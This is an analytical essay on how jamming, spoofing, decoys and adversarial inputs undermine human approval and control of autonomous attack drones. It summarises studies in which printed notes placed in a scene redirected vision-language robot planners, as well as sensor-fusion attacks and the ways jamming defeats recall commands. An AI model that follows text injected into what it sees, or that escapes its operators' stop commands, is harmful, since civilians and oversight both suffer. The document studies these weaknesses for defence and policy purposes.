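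Later stages can also magnify an error. In experiments on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting where the car would go. A one-second delay in the laser data made a detector that combines laser data with other sensor data miss a vehicle ten metres ahead.

A system with two sensors does not always give them equal weight. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems by corrupting either the camera images or the radar data. Moderate camera attacks badly degraded the combined picture, while radar attacks did much less damage. The systems relied heavily on the detailed camera images and filtered the sparse radar points. Such a system may be well protected against false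 radar echoes but poorly protected against corrupted camera images. However, the camera attacks were blurs and lens distortions, which degrade a system's overall performance but do not steer it towards a chosen false target.

An attacker might also deceive two sensors at once. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) simulated a coordinated attack with an infrared laser and false lidar returns, which produced phantom objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. An attacker could exploit the same weakness without a laser by using a metal decoy with a warm engine, which could fool a camera, a radar and a heat sensor simultaneously.

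The closest test to the brigade's case is *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), which tested printed decals designed for vehicle roofs seen from almost directly above. In simulation, none of four object detectors did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the adversarial decal than with a control of the same size. Much of the apparent effect on detectors came from having a large sticker on the roof, whatever its pattern. One model that labels images pixel by pixel did 12 points worse. The physical test detected no effect but was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, so it could not exclude the simulated result. The paper also cites two earlier studies that found such attacks much harder to carry out on real vehicles than on a screen.

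On this evidence, an adversarial sticker may not defeat a complete weapon, and a convincing solid decoy is more likely to. Text is a separate problem because the camera records a sign accurately, so checking the image against radar would reveal no error. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, put printed notes beside fruit and vegetables that a robot had to sort. The notes redirected the plans of three language models in 27, 29 and 5 per cent of trials. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a similar attack but gave the text directly to the model without a camera, so it describes its success rates as an upper limit. Newer models have since overtaken those that Samarakoon and colleagues used, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

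The defences tested are also relevant to human approval. One was to ask the same model, in a fresh session, whether the plan followed the original command. This substantially reduced the attacks' success, even though the second session was given the same picture, containing the same note. It could also compare the plan with the original command, which the attacker had not altered.

### What a person's approval adds

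Suppose that on an ordinary day the software proposes a wrong target 5 per cent of the time, and the person who approves targets catches 80 per cent of those errors. The share of proposals that end in a wrong attack is

wrong proposals × share not caught = 5% × 20% = 1%.

Now suppose the enemy deceives the software so that 30 per cent of proposals are wrong, and the deception also reaches the approver's screen, so that the approver catches only 10 per cent of them:

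30% × 90% = 27%.

Wrong attacks have become 27 times as common, although a person still approves every one. If the approver had kept catching 80 per cent of the errors, the rate of wrong attacks would have been only 6 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the approver's loss of independent information. An army that tests its approvers only against the software's ordinary mistakes will measure the 80 per cent catch rate and may never learn that it falls to 10 per cent when the sensor picture is false.

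Adding approvers does not help much if they all look at the same picture. A second person who independently caught 10 per cent of the remaining errors would lower the 27 per cent to only about 24 per cent, and one who relied on the same false clues as the first might catch none.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The person who approves a target can make a mistake without any enemy deception. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, twice killed allied airmen. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado with two men on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. SpaceNews reports that a battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and that a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 the following week.

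The operators identified the aircraft from icons on a screen rather than by eye. As MIT Technology Review explained, the icons showed the conclusions of the control station's computers. Operators had little reason to doubt a wrong icon. Agreement between three groups of people did not prevent the F/A-18 from being shot down. A military investigation, reported by Ricks (2004) in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

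Real missiles were also far rarer than friendly flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriot might have had to counter. If each flight had passed a battery once, and the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile and recognised all nine real missiles, it would have given 41 false warnings and nine true ones. About four in five warnings would have been false. An operator who knew only that the software was 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft would have been badly misled.

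Outside information might have helped the battery that hit the Tornado, but its communications suite was still in transit. Brookings judges that the automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown, but that working systems elsewhere might have prevented it. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost any aircraft over Iraq was bound to be American or British. A person could supply that context, but it didn't help the crew because their screen showed a missile.

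In CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's effort to make Patriot crews more vigilant after the shootdowns, attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. Outsiders cannot fully determine how much each factor contributed, because the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its classified findings. A similar mistake occurred as recently as December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

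### How far people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore increase an operator's automation bias, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training.

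Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified an aircraft, received advice and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias. The team thinks military education may be the reason but cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers taking a survey of about 12 minutes, and no enemy was trying to corrupt the advice.

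Other research points the same way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from the experts' own work, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

So trained operators may trust their software about as much as its normal record warrants, but that record is a poor guide when an enemy is deceiving the sensors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-rely most on aids that are consistently very accurate, so years of good performance may make operators especially likely to trust the software the first time an enemy deceives it.

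A careful operator can have sensible reasons for wrongly trusting the software over their own eyes. Suppose that on an ordinary day 95 of every 100 proposals are right and 5 are wrong, and that the operator, looking at the images, doubts 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. That makes 4 justified doubts and 19 mistaken ones, so after a few weeks the operator will probably learn to trust the software instead. If deception then makes 30 of every 100 proposals wrong, an operator who is just as good at spotting errors will have 24 justified doubts and 14 mistaken ones. It is now better to overrule the software when in doubt, but nothing on the screen shows the operator that this has changed.

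Telling operators to distrust the machine will not prevent every mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### When people notice what machines miss

Defenders of human approval reply that people understand context. A sentry knows what a market is and would not shoot a shopper for carrying a toy turtle. This argument is strong against deceptions that exploit quirks of software, as long as the person sees the camera's picture and not just the software's conclusion.

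| Deception | What a clear video would show the operator | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Plywood radar | Apparently a radar | A radar echo, a heat image or a scout's report |
| Adversarial pattern | An ordinary object with odd markings | A different recognition program |
| False radar or laser return | Nothing at that spot | A second sensor of another type |
| Poisoned recognition software | The real object under a wrong label | A program trained on separate data |
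| Text in the scene | A decoy with a sign on it | The model's written reasoning |

The last row has some experimental support. Samarakoon and colleagues found that a model whose plan had been redirected almost always mentioned the note in its reasoning, so a person reading that reasoning would have had a good chance of catching the problem.

The reply is weakest against old-fashioned decoys, because a convincing physical object can fool the operator as well as the software. Context may still give the decoy away. A radar with no wheel tracks behind it and no crew in two days of observation is suspicious, but noticing this takes information from outside the drone's few seconds of video. Enemies can also design disguises to fool both people and software. Yan and colleagues matched the clothing they designed to military camouflage colours so that people would overlook it too, but they measured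 only how closely its colours matched the surroundings and did not test it on human observers.

Context can even mislead the operator if the enemy has also spoofed the drone's position. The operator may approve a doubtful match because they think the vehicle on the screen is in a field empty of civilians, when it is in a different field.

An army can make approval more independent by having the operator identify the target before seeing the software's label. People in the West Point experiment gave their own identification before they saw any advice, and a ground station could require the same by showing the picture first. Trainers could also mix decoys into exercises so that operators keep finding errors. Both measures take time, and the brigade's operator has only ten seconds to spare. Video also takes up far more of the control link than a label does, so an enemy who jams part of the link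 may leave the operator with only the label.

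## Handing decisions to a person when the link may be jammed

Engineers call the passing of a decision between a machine and a person a transfer of control. If a weapon needs a person's approval, its designers must decide before launch who will receive its requests, how long it will wait for an answer, and what default action it will take if none arrives in time. Ordinary radio faults trigger the default action occasionally, but an enemy with a jammer can trigger it on every flight.

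### Lessons from an office assistant

Research on office software offers a useful way to analyse these choices. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first appeared in 2002) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant acted for one person. The hardest judgement it regularly had to make was whether that person would reach a meeting on time, and the person usually had better information about this than the software did.

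The first version of the assistant learned from past examples when to leave a decision to its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team therefore set a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant decided for itself, but this caused new failures. One assistant ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. A third applied a learned rule correctly and postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

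The team concluded that a fixed time limit works well only where the software's decision is about as good as the person's. They replaced it with a planned sequence of steps. An assistant might ask its user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and only then decide. The brigade's drone could similarly ask the operator, circle, ask a second operator through a relay aircraft, and then carry out its default action.

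### Putting a value on waiting

Scerri and colleagues compare such plans by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. For a plan that asks one person and waits indefinitely,

expected utility = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

P(t) describes how likely a reply is at time t. Q(t) is the expected quality of the person's decision at that time, which depends on how often the person is wrong and how serious the mistakes are. W(t) is the loss from waiting until then. The integral adds up the results over all possible reply times.

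If the machine takes the decision back at time T, the calculation has two parts:

expected utility = value of replies before T + chance of silence until T × [Q of the default action − W(T)].

The model also includes actions that buy time, such as postponing a meeting, each with a price of its own.

According to the model, no single plan is best in every situation, but a machine should stop waiting once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If the chance of a reply and the loss from another minute's wait never change, a machine that was right to start waiting should never stop. Extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because it makes little difference if the person is about to answer or cannot answer at all.

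In the office, P(t) depended mostly on where the user was. People took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. The team could estimate these figures because nobody was trying to change them. A drone's designers cannot treat the chance of a reply as a fixed property of the operator, because the enemy can greatly reduce it by jamming the link.

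### When the enemy chooses the silence and the errors

Suppose the brigade's drone has found three vehicles parked close together. One is the radar, and the drone requests a decision about which to attack. Attacking the right vehicle is worth 1, attacking a wrong one −5, and abandoning the attack 0. An operator who answers picks the right vehicle 95 per cent of the time, so an answer is worth

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70.

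Heavy jamming leaves only a 10 per cent chance that an answer arrives in time. To keep the sum short, waiting costs nothing. If the drone chooses a vehicle itself when it gets no answer, and its software is right 80 per cent of the time, that choice is worth 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20. The whole plan is then worth

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × (−0.20) = −0.11.

With software that is right 90 per cent of the time, the result is 0.43. If spoofing cuts the software's accuracy to 60 per cent, the result falls to −1.19. A drone that abandons the attack when it receives no reply scores 0.07 in all three cases, because its software's choice never takes effect.

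With these values, attacking on silence beats abandoning only if the software is right more than five times in six, or about 83 per cent of the time. The chance of a reply does not affect that threshold. It affects how much the default action matters, which is why jamming and deception do so much more damage together than apart. Suppose that without jamming 95 per cent of requests get an answer, and that the software is right 90 per cent of the time without deception and 60 per cent with it:

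| Conditions | Attack on silence | Abandon on silence |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Deception only | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Jamming only | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Jamming and deception | −1.19 | 0.07 |

For a drone that attacks when it gets no reply, deception alone lowers the value by about 0.09 and jamming alone by about 0.26, but the two together lower it by nearly 1.9. Deception causes the software to make errors, and jamming removes the person who would have caught most of them. Testers who try jamming and decoys separately could therefore pass a weapon that would fail badly against both at once. The table also assumes that deception affects only the software, which favors the operator. A physical decoy may fool the operator too, and the operator's answer is then worth much less than 0.70.

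Silence on the link is a clue that something is wrong. An enemy who jams the approaches to a radar may well have put out a plywood copy of it too. If deception accompanies more than about 22 per cent of silences, the software's average accuracy during silence drops below the five-in-six threshold, even though it is right 90 per cent of the time on a test range. The default action should depend on the software's accuracy during jamming, which an army is unlikely to know before a war.

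The values matter as much as the probabilities. If leaving the radar intact is worth −1, because it may shoot down a crewed aircraft the next day, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. If a wrong attack is worth −20 instead of −5, the threshold rises to just over 95 per cent, and even the operator is not accurate enough to justify attacking. Choosing a default action therefore requires judging how much danger to bystanders a target is worth. A commander should make that judgement, but an engineer may make it without noticing when filling in a settings file.

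### When to ask and how long to circle

The drone can request a decision before it enters the jamming. A picture sent from further away is blurrier but more likely to reach the operator. If an operator looking at that picture would be right 90 per cent of the time, an answer is worth 0.40. If the chance of getting an answer is 80 per cent, asking early is worth 0.32, compared with 0.07 for asking late. Both figures assume that the drone abandons the attack if it gets no answer. The vehicles may move in the meantime, so the drone must still be able to recognise the one the operator picked.

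Asking a second person helps only if the request takes a different path. If two operators each have an independent 10 per cent chance of answering, the chance that at least one answers is 19 per cent. If both depend on the same frequency or relay, the chance may stay at 10 per cent however many operators are asked.

How long a drone should circle while waiting for an answer depends on why the link is silent. Suppose a hill and a jammer are equally likely to be blocking the signal. If it is a hill, each circuit has a 50 per cent chance of bringing an answer; if it is a jammer, no circuit will. The first circuit then has a 25 per cent chance of success. Each silent circuit makes jamming more likely, so the chance falls to 17 per cent for the second, 10 per cent for the third and under 6 per cent for the fourth. Each circuit also burns fuel and gives gunners another shot at the drone. If this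 counts as a loss of 0.05 per circuit, the first three are worth flying and the fourth is not.

An enemy can exploit this reasoning by letting an occasional message through. The link then appears poor rather than jammed, so the drone keeps circling within range of the guns. Designers can limit this exposure by capping the number of circuits, regardless of the link's estimated condition.

### Default actions

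An enemy who knows a weapon's default action can produce it on demand, and can discover it by jamming a few drones and watching what they do. Every option has a weakness:

| Default action | What an enemy gains by jamming | How the enemy can gain more |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | No person checks the target | Place decoys where a strike will do the most harm |
| Abandon the attack | Every target within the jammer's range is safe | Spread cheap jammers among valuable targets |
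| Loiter | Time to move the target or shoot the drone down | Let a few messages through to keep it circling |
| Return | The drone leaves, and may reveal its launch site | Spoof its position so that it lands elsewhere |
| Self-destruct | A radio signal destroys an expensive weapon | Choose where the wreckage falls |

Attacking when nothing arrives from the operator differs from the other defaults because its failures are likely to kill people whom nobody meant to attack. With the other defaults, the army mostly risks losing a mission or a drone, although a drone that returns with a live warhead endangers its own side, and one that blows itself up over a town endangers everyone below.

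For some weapons, it makes sense to attack when no reply comes. If a missile is a few seconds from a crewed ship, doing nothing might be worth −20, which is worse than a wrong shot at −5. The ship's gun also fires at objects that are close to the ship and flying straight at it, so there are fewer things it can mistake for a missile. The brigade's drone has less reason to attack without a reply, because the radar it is looking for will probably still be somewhere in the farmland tomorrow, when the brigade can try again.

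The arithmetic covers only one flight, so it overstates the case for abandoning the attack. An enemy who finds that jamming turns every drone away will jam everywhere, and the drones will then be almost useless to the army. Its commanders would come under strong pressure to change the default in the middle of a war, probably through a software update with little testing. To keep a cautious default, an army needs links that are hard to jam, or targets that operators can choose before the drone reaches the jammer.

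"Abandon" is also an incomplete instruction, because a drone that breaks off is still in the air with fuel and a warhead. A usable default is a sequence of steps, such as making the warhead safe, circling three times, flying home by a preset route and, if the navigation checks disagree, landing as soon as the camera shows open ground. An enemy will look for the weakest step. In the unproven story of the captured American drone, the Iranian engineer described jamming the link and then spoofing the drone's navigation on the flight home.

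The default action can also depend on how far the operator has got in making the decision. If the operator has picked the middle vehicle and approved the attack, and jamming begins five seconds later, a drone that continues is carrying out a person's choice, though the operator can no longer recall it. If jamming begins before the operator has answered, a drone that continues is acting on its software's choice, which no person has approved. A rule based only on whether the link is up or down treats both cases the same way.

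### Limits set at launch

Limits on time, area and target type are stored on the drone, so they need no link. The 2012 Department of Defense directive explicitly required only that a weapon keep to the intended timeframe. The 2023 version added the intended area and left room for other constraints. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive.

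A time limit is the hardest limit for an enemy to attack. An ordinary quartz clock that starts at launch will be wrong by only a small fraction of a second after forty minutes, and a radio signal cannot alter it. But if the drone resets its clock from satellite signals, an enemy can change the time by spoofing them. A reliable timer also limits how far the drone can stray. At 50 metres a second, it can cover 120 kilometres in forty minutes, so the timer cannot protect a particular village, but it does prevent the drone from still searching hours later.

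The limit on area is easier to defeat because it depends on the drone's reported position. Commanders can compensate by allowing attacks only some distance inside the boundary. The slow false drift described earlier, at 1 metre a second, would put the drone 2.4 kilometres off course over the whole forty-minute search. To be sure of staying inside the 10-by-15-kilometre area, the drone could attack only where its reported position was at least 2.4 kilometres from every edge. That leaves a rectangle of 5.2 by 10.2 kilometres, about a third of the area. If better sensors held the error to 500 metres, the drone could still attack in 84 per cent of the original area.

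Decoys can defeat the limit on target type. That limit can also fail at the same time as the limit on area. A drone that strays outside its area and over a farm depot may find many more lorries there than testers showed its software, which raises the chance of a false match.

Whether authorisation given at launch still counts as human control depends on what the commander decided. The brigade's commander considered the houses and roads in a particular stretch of farmland and judged the risk acceptable for forty minutes. That judgement still applies if spoofing moves the drone 300 metres in the middle of that farmland. If spoofing moves it 20 kilometres, the software still follows the order exactly, but over people the commander never considered. Even if the drone finds and destroys a real enemy radar there, nobody had judged the danger to the people living next to it.

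Nobody thinks that a commander loses control of a howitzer because the wind carries a shell wide. Gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter and can keep that distance from a school. Spoofing is harder to allow for because an enemy chooses the size and direction of the error. But if the staff expected spoofing, estimated the largest error that their navigation checks would miss, and set a margin to match, an error within that margin is much like the scatter of shells, because the commander knew about the risk and accepted it.

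A drone without a working link can apply a crude version of the same reasoning. Its authorisation to attack could lapse whenever the position estimates from its satellite receiver, motion sensors and camera differ by more than the margin. An enemy could trigger the lapse with clumsy spoofing, but that would only make the drone abandon its attack.

### The sentence that left US policy

For its first decade, the US Department of Defense directive of 2012 included an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such weapons would not select and engage anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

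Suppose operators send a drone to attack three radars in an orchard, and the link fails on the way. Under the 2012 rule, the drone could still attack those three. If the radars had left, it could not look for another along the road.

The 2023 version omits this sentence without giving a reason, and the Pentagon does not appear to have explained the omission elsewhere. Scharre annotated the new text, pointing out the changes he thought most significant. He notes new wording about autonomous modes in the clause that used to contain the sentence, but does not discuss the deletion.

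The most likely explanation may be that the drafters thought the sentence redundant. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if its makers intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's 2023 text exempts such a weapon from a special senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to act as an autonomous weapon. A fallback program that looks for new targets when the link fails is such a mode. Three senior officials would have to approve a weapon with that fallback before formal development, and three again before fielding, unless an exception applied, such as the one for some purely defensive uses. The same rules would apply if an army added the fallback to a drone it already owned.

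The old sentence was also less absolute than it sounds. It appeared in a list of uses that did not need senior review, and a weapon outside the list needed approval from senior officials, much as it does now. On this reading, a drone that picks new targets after losing its link needed special permission in 2012 and still does. But the sentence did say "must", so a stricter reading was possible, and the 2012 text stated the rule in one place, so readers did not have to piece it together from definitions.

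The two versions treat accidents of design differently. The old rule covered how a weapon behaved after losing communications, whatever its makers intended. The current review requirement depends on their intention. A tracker might lose both its link and its target, then lock on to a similar lorry nearby. Because nobody intended an autonomous mode, the weapon might not go to the senior officials for review. General duties to test the weapon and minimise failures would still apply, but the glossary states that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets".

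Another change makes the link more important for some supervised weapons. The 2012 text let operator-supervised weapons skip the senior review when they defended crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Scharre explains that such weapons had to be located with people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 text dropped that condition and extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These weapons may engage only equipment, not people. Their supervisors may now be far away and dependent on a radio link, but the directive has no specific rule for what the weapons should do when jamming cuts that link.

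The new wording is stricter in one respect. The 2012 text required a weapon that could not complete an engagement as intended to break off or "seek" further input from its operator before continuing. The 2023 text replaced "seek" with "obtain". Read literally, the older text let a jammed weapon send a request and carry on without an answer, which the newer text does not allow. This rule applies only once a weapon cannot keep to the intended time, area or other constraints, so a drone that loses its link inside the farmland, with fifteen minutes left, does not have to stop.

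### Self-guided final approach in Ukraine

Jamming is pushing armies towards autonomy, but mostly a limited form of it. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering press, reports that pilots in Ukraine still fly drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. It adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

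A pilot most needs self-guidance in the last stretch of flight, when trees and buildings block the descending drone's signal and the drone nears any jammer protecting the target. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software then follows it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. Jamming that begins after the software locks on no longer prevents the strike. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the pilot still chose the target.

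Ukraine has tested this technology with drones from seven companies, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each company had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase. It also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of that year, and that a person still decides whether to strike.

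The test is good evidence that the method works, but it gives little indication of how reliable each product is. A system that hits its target 60 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of passing such a test. The ministry's description also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or similar vehicles nearby. A drone that reliably hits the only vehicle in a field may still switch to the wrong one in a convoy.

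Once self-guidance prevents a jammer from stopping a drone in its final approach, defenders have more reason to spend money on smoke, nets and decoys, or to jam earlier, before the pilot has found a target. They would then target the drone's camera more often, and a deceived drone can hit the wrong thing instead of just missing.

### When the machine selects the target

A test in Sweden went further than guidance. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a drone chose what to bomb within a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of that article, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), the small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in January 2026, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an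 explosive. People had defined the mission, set the limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

This was an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, because no person selected the vehicle. It was not the first such weapon. InternetUA cites the Harpy, an Israeli munition in service since the 1990s, which searches for radar transmissions and can attack a radar whose location nobody knew at launch. The Swedish drone did something comparable with a camera. A camera can in principle recognise far more kinds of target than a radio receiver, so it can also mistake far more kinds of object for a target.

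The test showed that the drone could select and strike a target without a person. The link to the drone stayed up throughout, so the pilot could presumably have stepped in, and the test did not show what the drone would have done if jamming had blocked the pilot's attempt to stop it.

The drone's software came from the Swedish company Scaleout. Its *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that the demonstration took place at an event run by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and that onboard logic selects targets according to the mission's needs. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a fuller engineering account, describes a system tested in the same winter at −18°C. It names a different drone and doesn't mention a weapon being released, so it may describe another flight.

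That system looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. It estimated each object's position, scored the objects with a weighted formula and pursued the one with the highest score. It updated the ranking continuously, so the drone could switch to a more valuable target without an operator if one came into view. A commander who sets the formula's weights before launch has some influence over the result, but only by ranking types of vehicle, not by choosing a particular one. A decoy of the most valuable type would draw the drone away from everything else.

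Scaleout also describes a step in which guidance can become target selection. When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known location and keeps looking, then resumes the pursuit once it detects the target again with enough confidence. But the vehicle it detects may not be the one it lost. A lorry that drives at 15 metres a second and spends 10 seconds behind trees could be anywhere within 150 metres of where it disappeared. Resuming the pursuit is guidance if there is only one lorry in that circle, but if there are three, the software is choosing among them, even though a pilot selected the original target. Smoke alone might cause this, without jamming or access to the software.

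Designers could make the pilot's choice of target expire when the drone loses sight of the target for a few seconds, or whenever more than one candidate is in range. The drone would then have to request a new choice from the pilot. If jamming blocked the request, the drone would take its default action. This would prevent some strikes that would otherwise succeed, which is presumably why an army under pressure might leave the requirement out.

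Systems that find targets but leave the decision to strike to a person fall between guidance and full selection. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) relays a report in The Telegraph on eight British quadcopters that flew together in tests in Wales. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets, and a person gave the go-ahead to strike. Whether such a swarm is autonomous depends on what the person approves. The person selects the targets if they approve each target vehicle the swarm suggests, but the swarm selects them if the person approves only the attack as a whole. Jamming affects this design more than the others because the drones need the link only after they have found and tracked their targets. If the link is jammed at that point, whether they strike depends on their default action.

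Evidence that machines have selected targets in combat is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a one-off test of its drones two years earlier. The operators sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. If the company's account is accurate, the mission had no meaningful limit on target type, and the safety of anyone else in the area depended entirely on where and when the crew launched the drones.

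Ukraine has made a similar allegation against Russia. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks. They believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the drone's final target. The investigators belong to one side in the war, but wreckage is better evidence than a manufacturer's recollection. Even if they are right about the software, the drone crashed before reaching its target, so the three deaths are not evidence of how well it chose that target.

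## Stop commands and partly compromised weapons

Twenty minutes into the drone's search, a scout reports that families fleeing a nearby town have camped in the farmland. The commander's decision to authorise the attack was reasonable, but this report is a good reason to call it off. The commander's ability to do so under jamming depends on whether the drone attacks until someone stops it or only while someone keeps renewing its permission.

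### Stopping on command or running out of permission

A recall weapon continues its mission until it receives a stop command, while a permit weapon continues only as long as it keeps receiving messages that renew its permission. Engineers already use permits for dangerous civilian machinery. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, describes operations that can run only while a permit is in force and that stop when the protective equipment can no longer guarantee protection. Unlike a weapon, the collider has no enemy trying to shut it down.

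| Design | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy forges a message |
|---|---|---|
| Recall weapon | The stop command never arrives, so the attack goes ahead | A false stop command ends the attack |
| Permit weapon | Permission runs out, so the attack ends | False renewals keep the attack going after the commander has withdrawn permission |

The families are in danger if the drone attacks after the commander has called it off. With a recall weapon, jamming is enough to cause this, even unintentionally, because an enemy who jams every drone in the area also blocks the recall. With a permit weapon, the enemy has to forge renewals, which is much harder if the drone checks signatures. However, a cheap jammer can halt every permit weapon within range.

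Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls a weapon fail-safe if, after losing its link, it engages only targets that people have already authorised. A fail-deadly weapon can engage new targets, and a fail-dangerous weapon can do so only to defend itself. Even a weapon that is fail-safe in this sense could carry out an attack that its commander is trying to cancel, because a person authorised the target before the link failed, whereas a permit weapon would stop.

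The designers of a permit weapon must choose how long each renewal lasts. Suppose the ground station sends a renewal every 10 seconds and each lasts 60 seconds, so that permission lapses only after six messages in a row are lost. If the link loses one message in five at random, permission will lapse on about 1 per cent of forty-minute flights, rising to about 86 per cent if jamming increases the loss to one in two.

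But a commander who stops sending renewals may have to wait a minute for the last one to expire, and the drone needs only 30 seconds to reach a vehicle it has recognised. Renewals that last 20 seconds would expire in time, but two lost messages in a row would then interrupt the mission. With one message in five going missing, that would happen seven or eight times a flight. Sending a renewal every 2 seconds would cut the interruptions to about one flight in 10,000, but the enemy can find a ground station more easily the more often it transmits. A weapon can also combine the two designs, so that an explicit stop command takes effect at once if the link works and the permission expires if it doesn't.

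In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon whose link flickers on and off should immediately lose permission to fire but regain it slowly. If one clean message or position fix restores full permission, an enemy can pulse a jammer to influence when the weapon may fire. Oktenli would require persistent evidence, confirmation from an independent source or fresh input from the operator before restoring permission. A change in the target track, the position estimate or the software would cancel any permission that rested on the old one.

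Like any cautious default action, this rule gives enemies a reason to jam all the time. Oktenli replies that they are jamming anyway, and that a weapon firing on bad evidence has not defeated the jammer. A weapon that loses permission to fire could still navigate, track and relay data. This only partly answers the objection, because a radar that the drone may watch but not attack is still working. If the drone can get the radar's position back to the brigade, though, artillery may be able to hit the radar.

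### Proving that a command is genuine

A digital signature lets the drone check who sent a command. The ground station holds a secret signing key, and the drone holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. If an enemy changes one digit of the command, the signature no longer matches. An enemy who captures the drone gets only the public key and cannot use it to command other drones.

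A signature does not show that a message is new, so the station also numbers its messages, and the drone rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. This prevents simple replay, but an enemy can still jam the drone while recording the renewals it misses, then deliver them after the commander has withdrawn permission. The drone would accept them because their numbers are higher than any it has seen. To reject them, the drone needs an expiry time in each message and a clock that the enemy cannot reset. Or it can send the station a fresh random number each time and accept only a prompt, signed reply containing that number.

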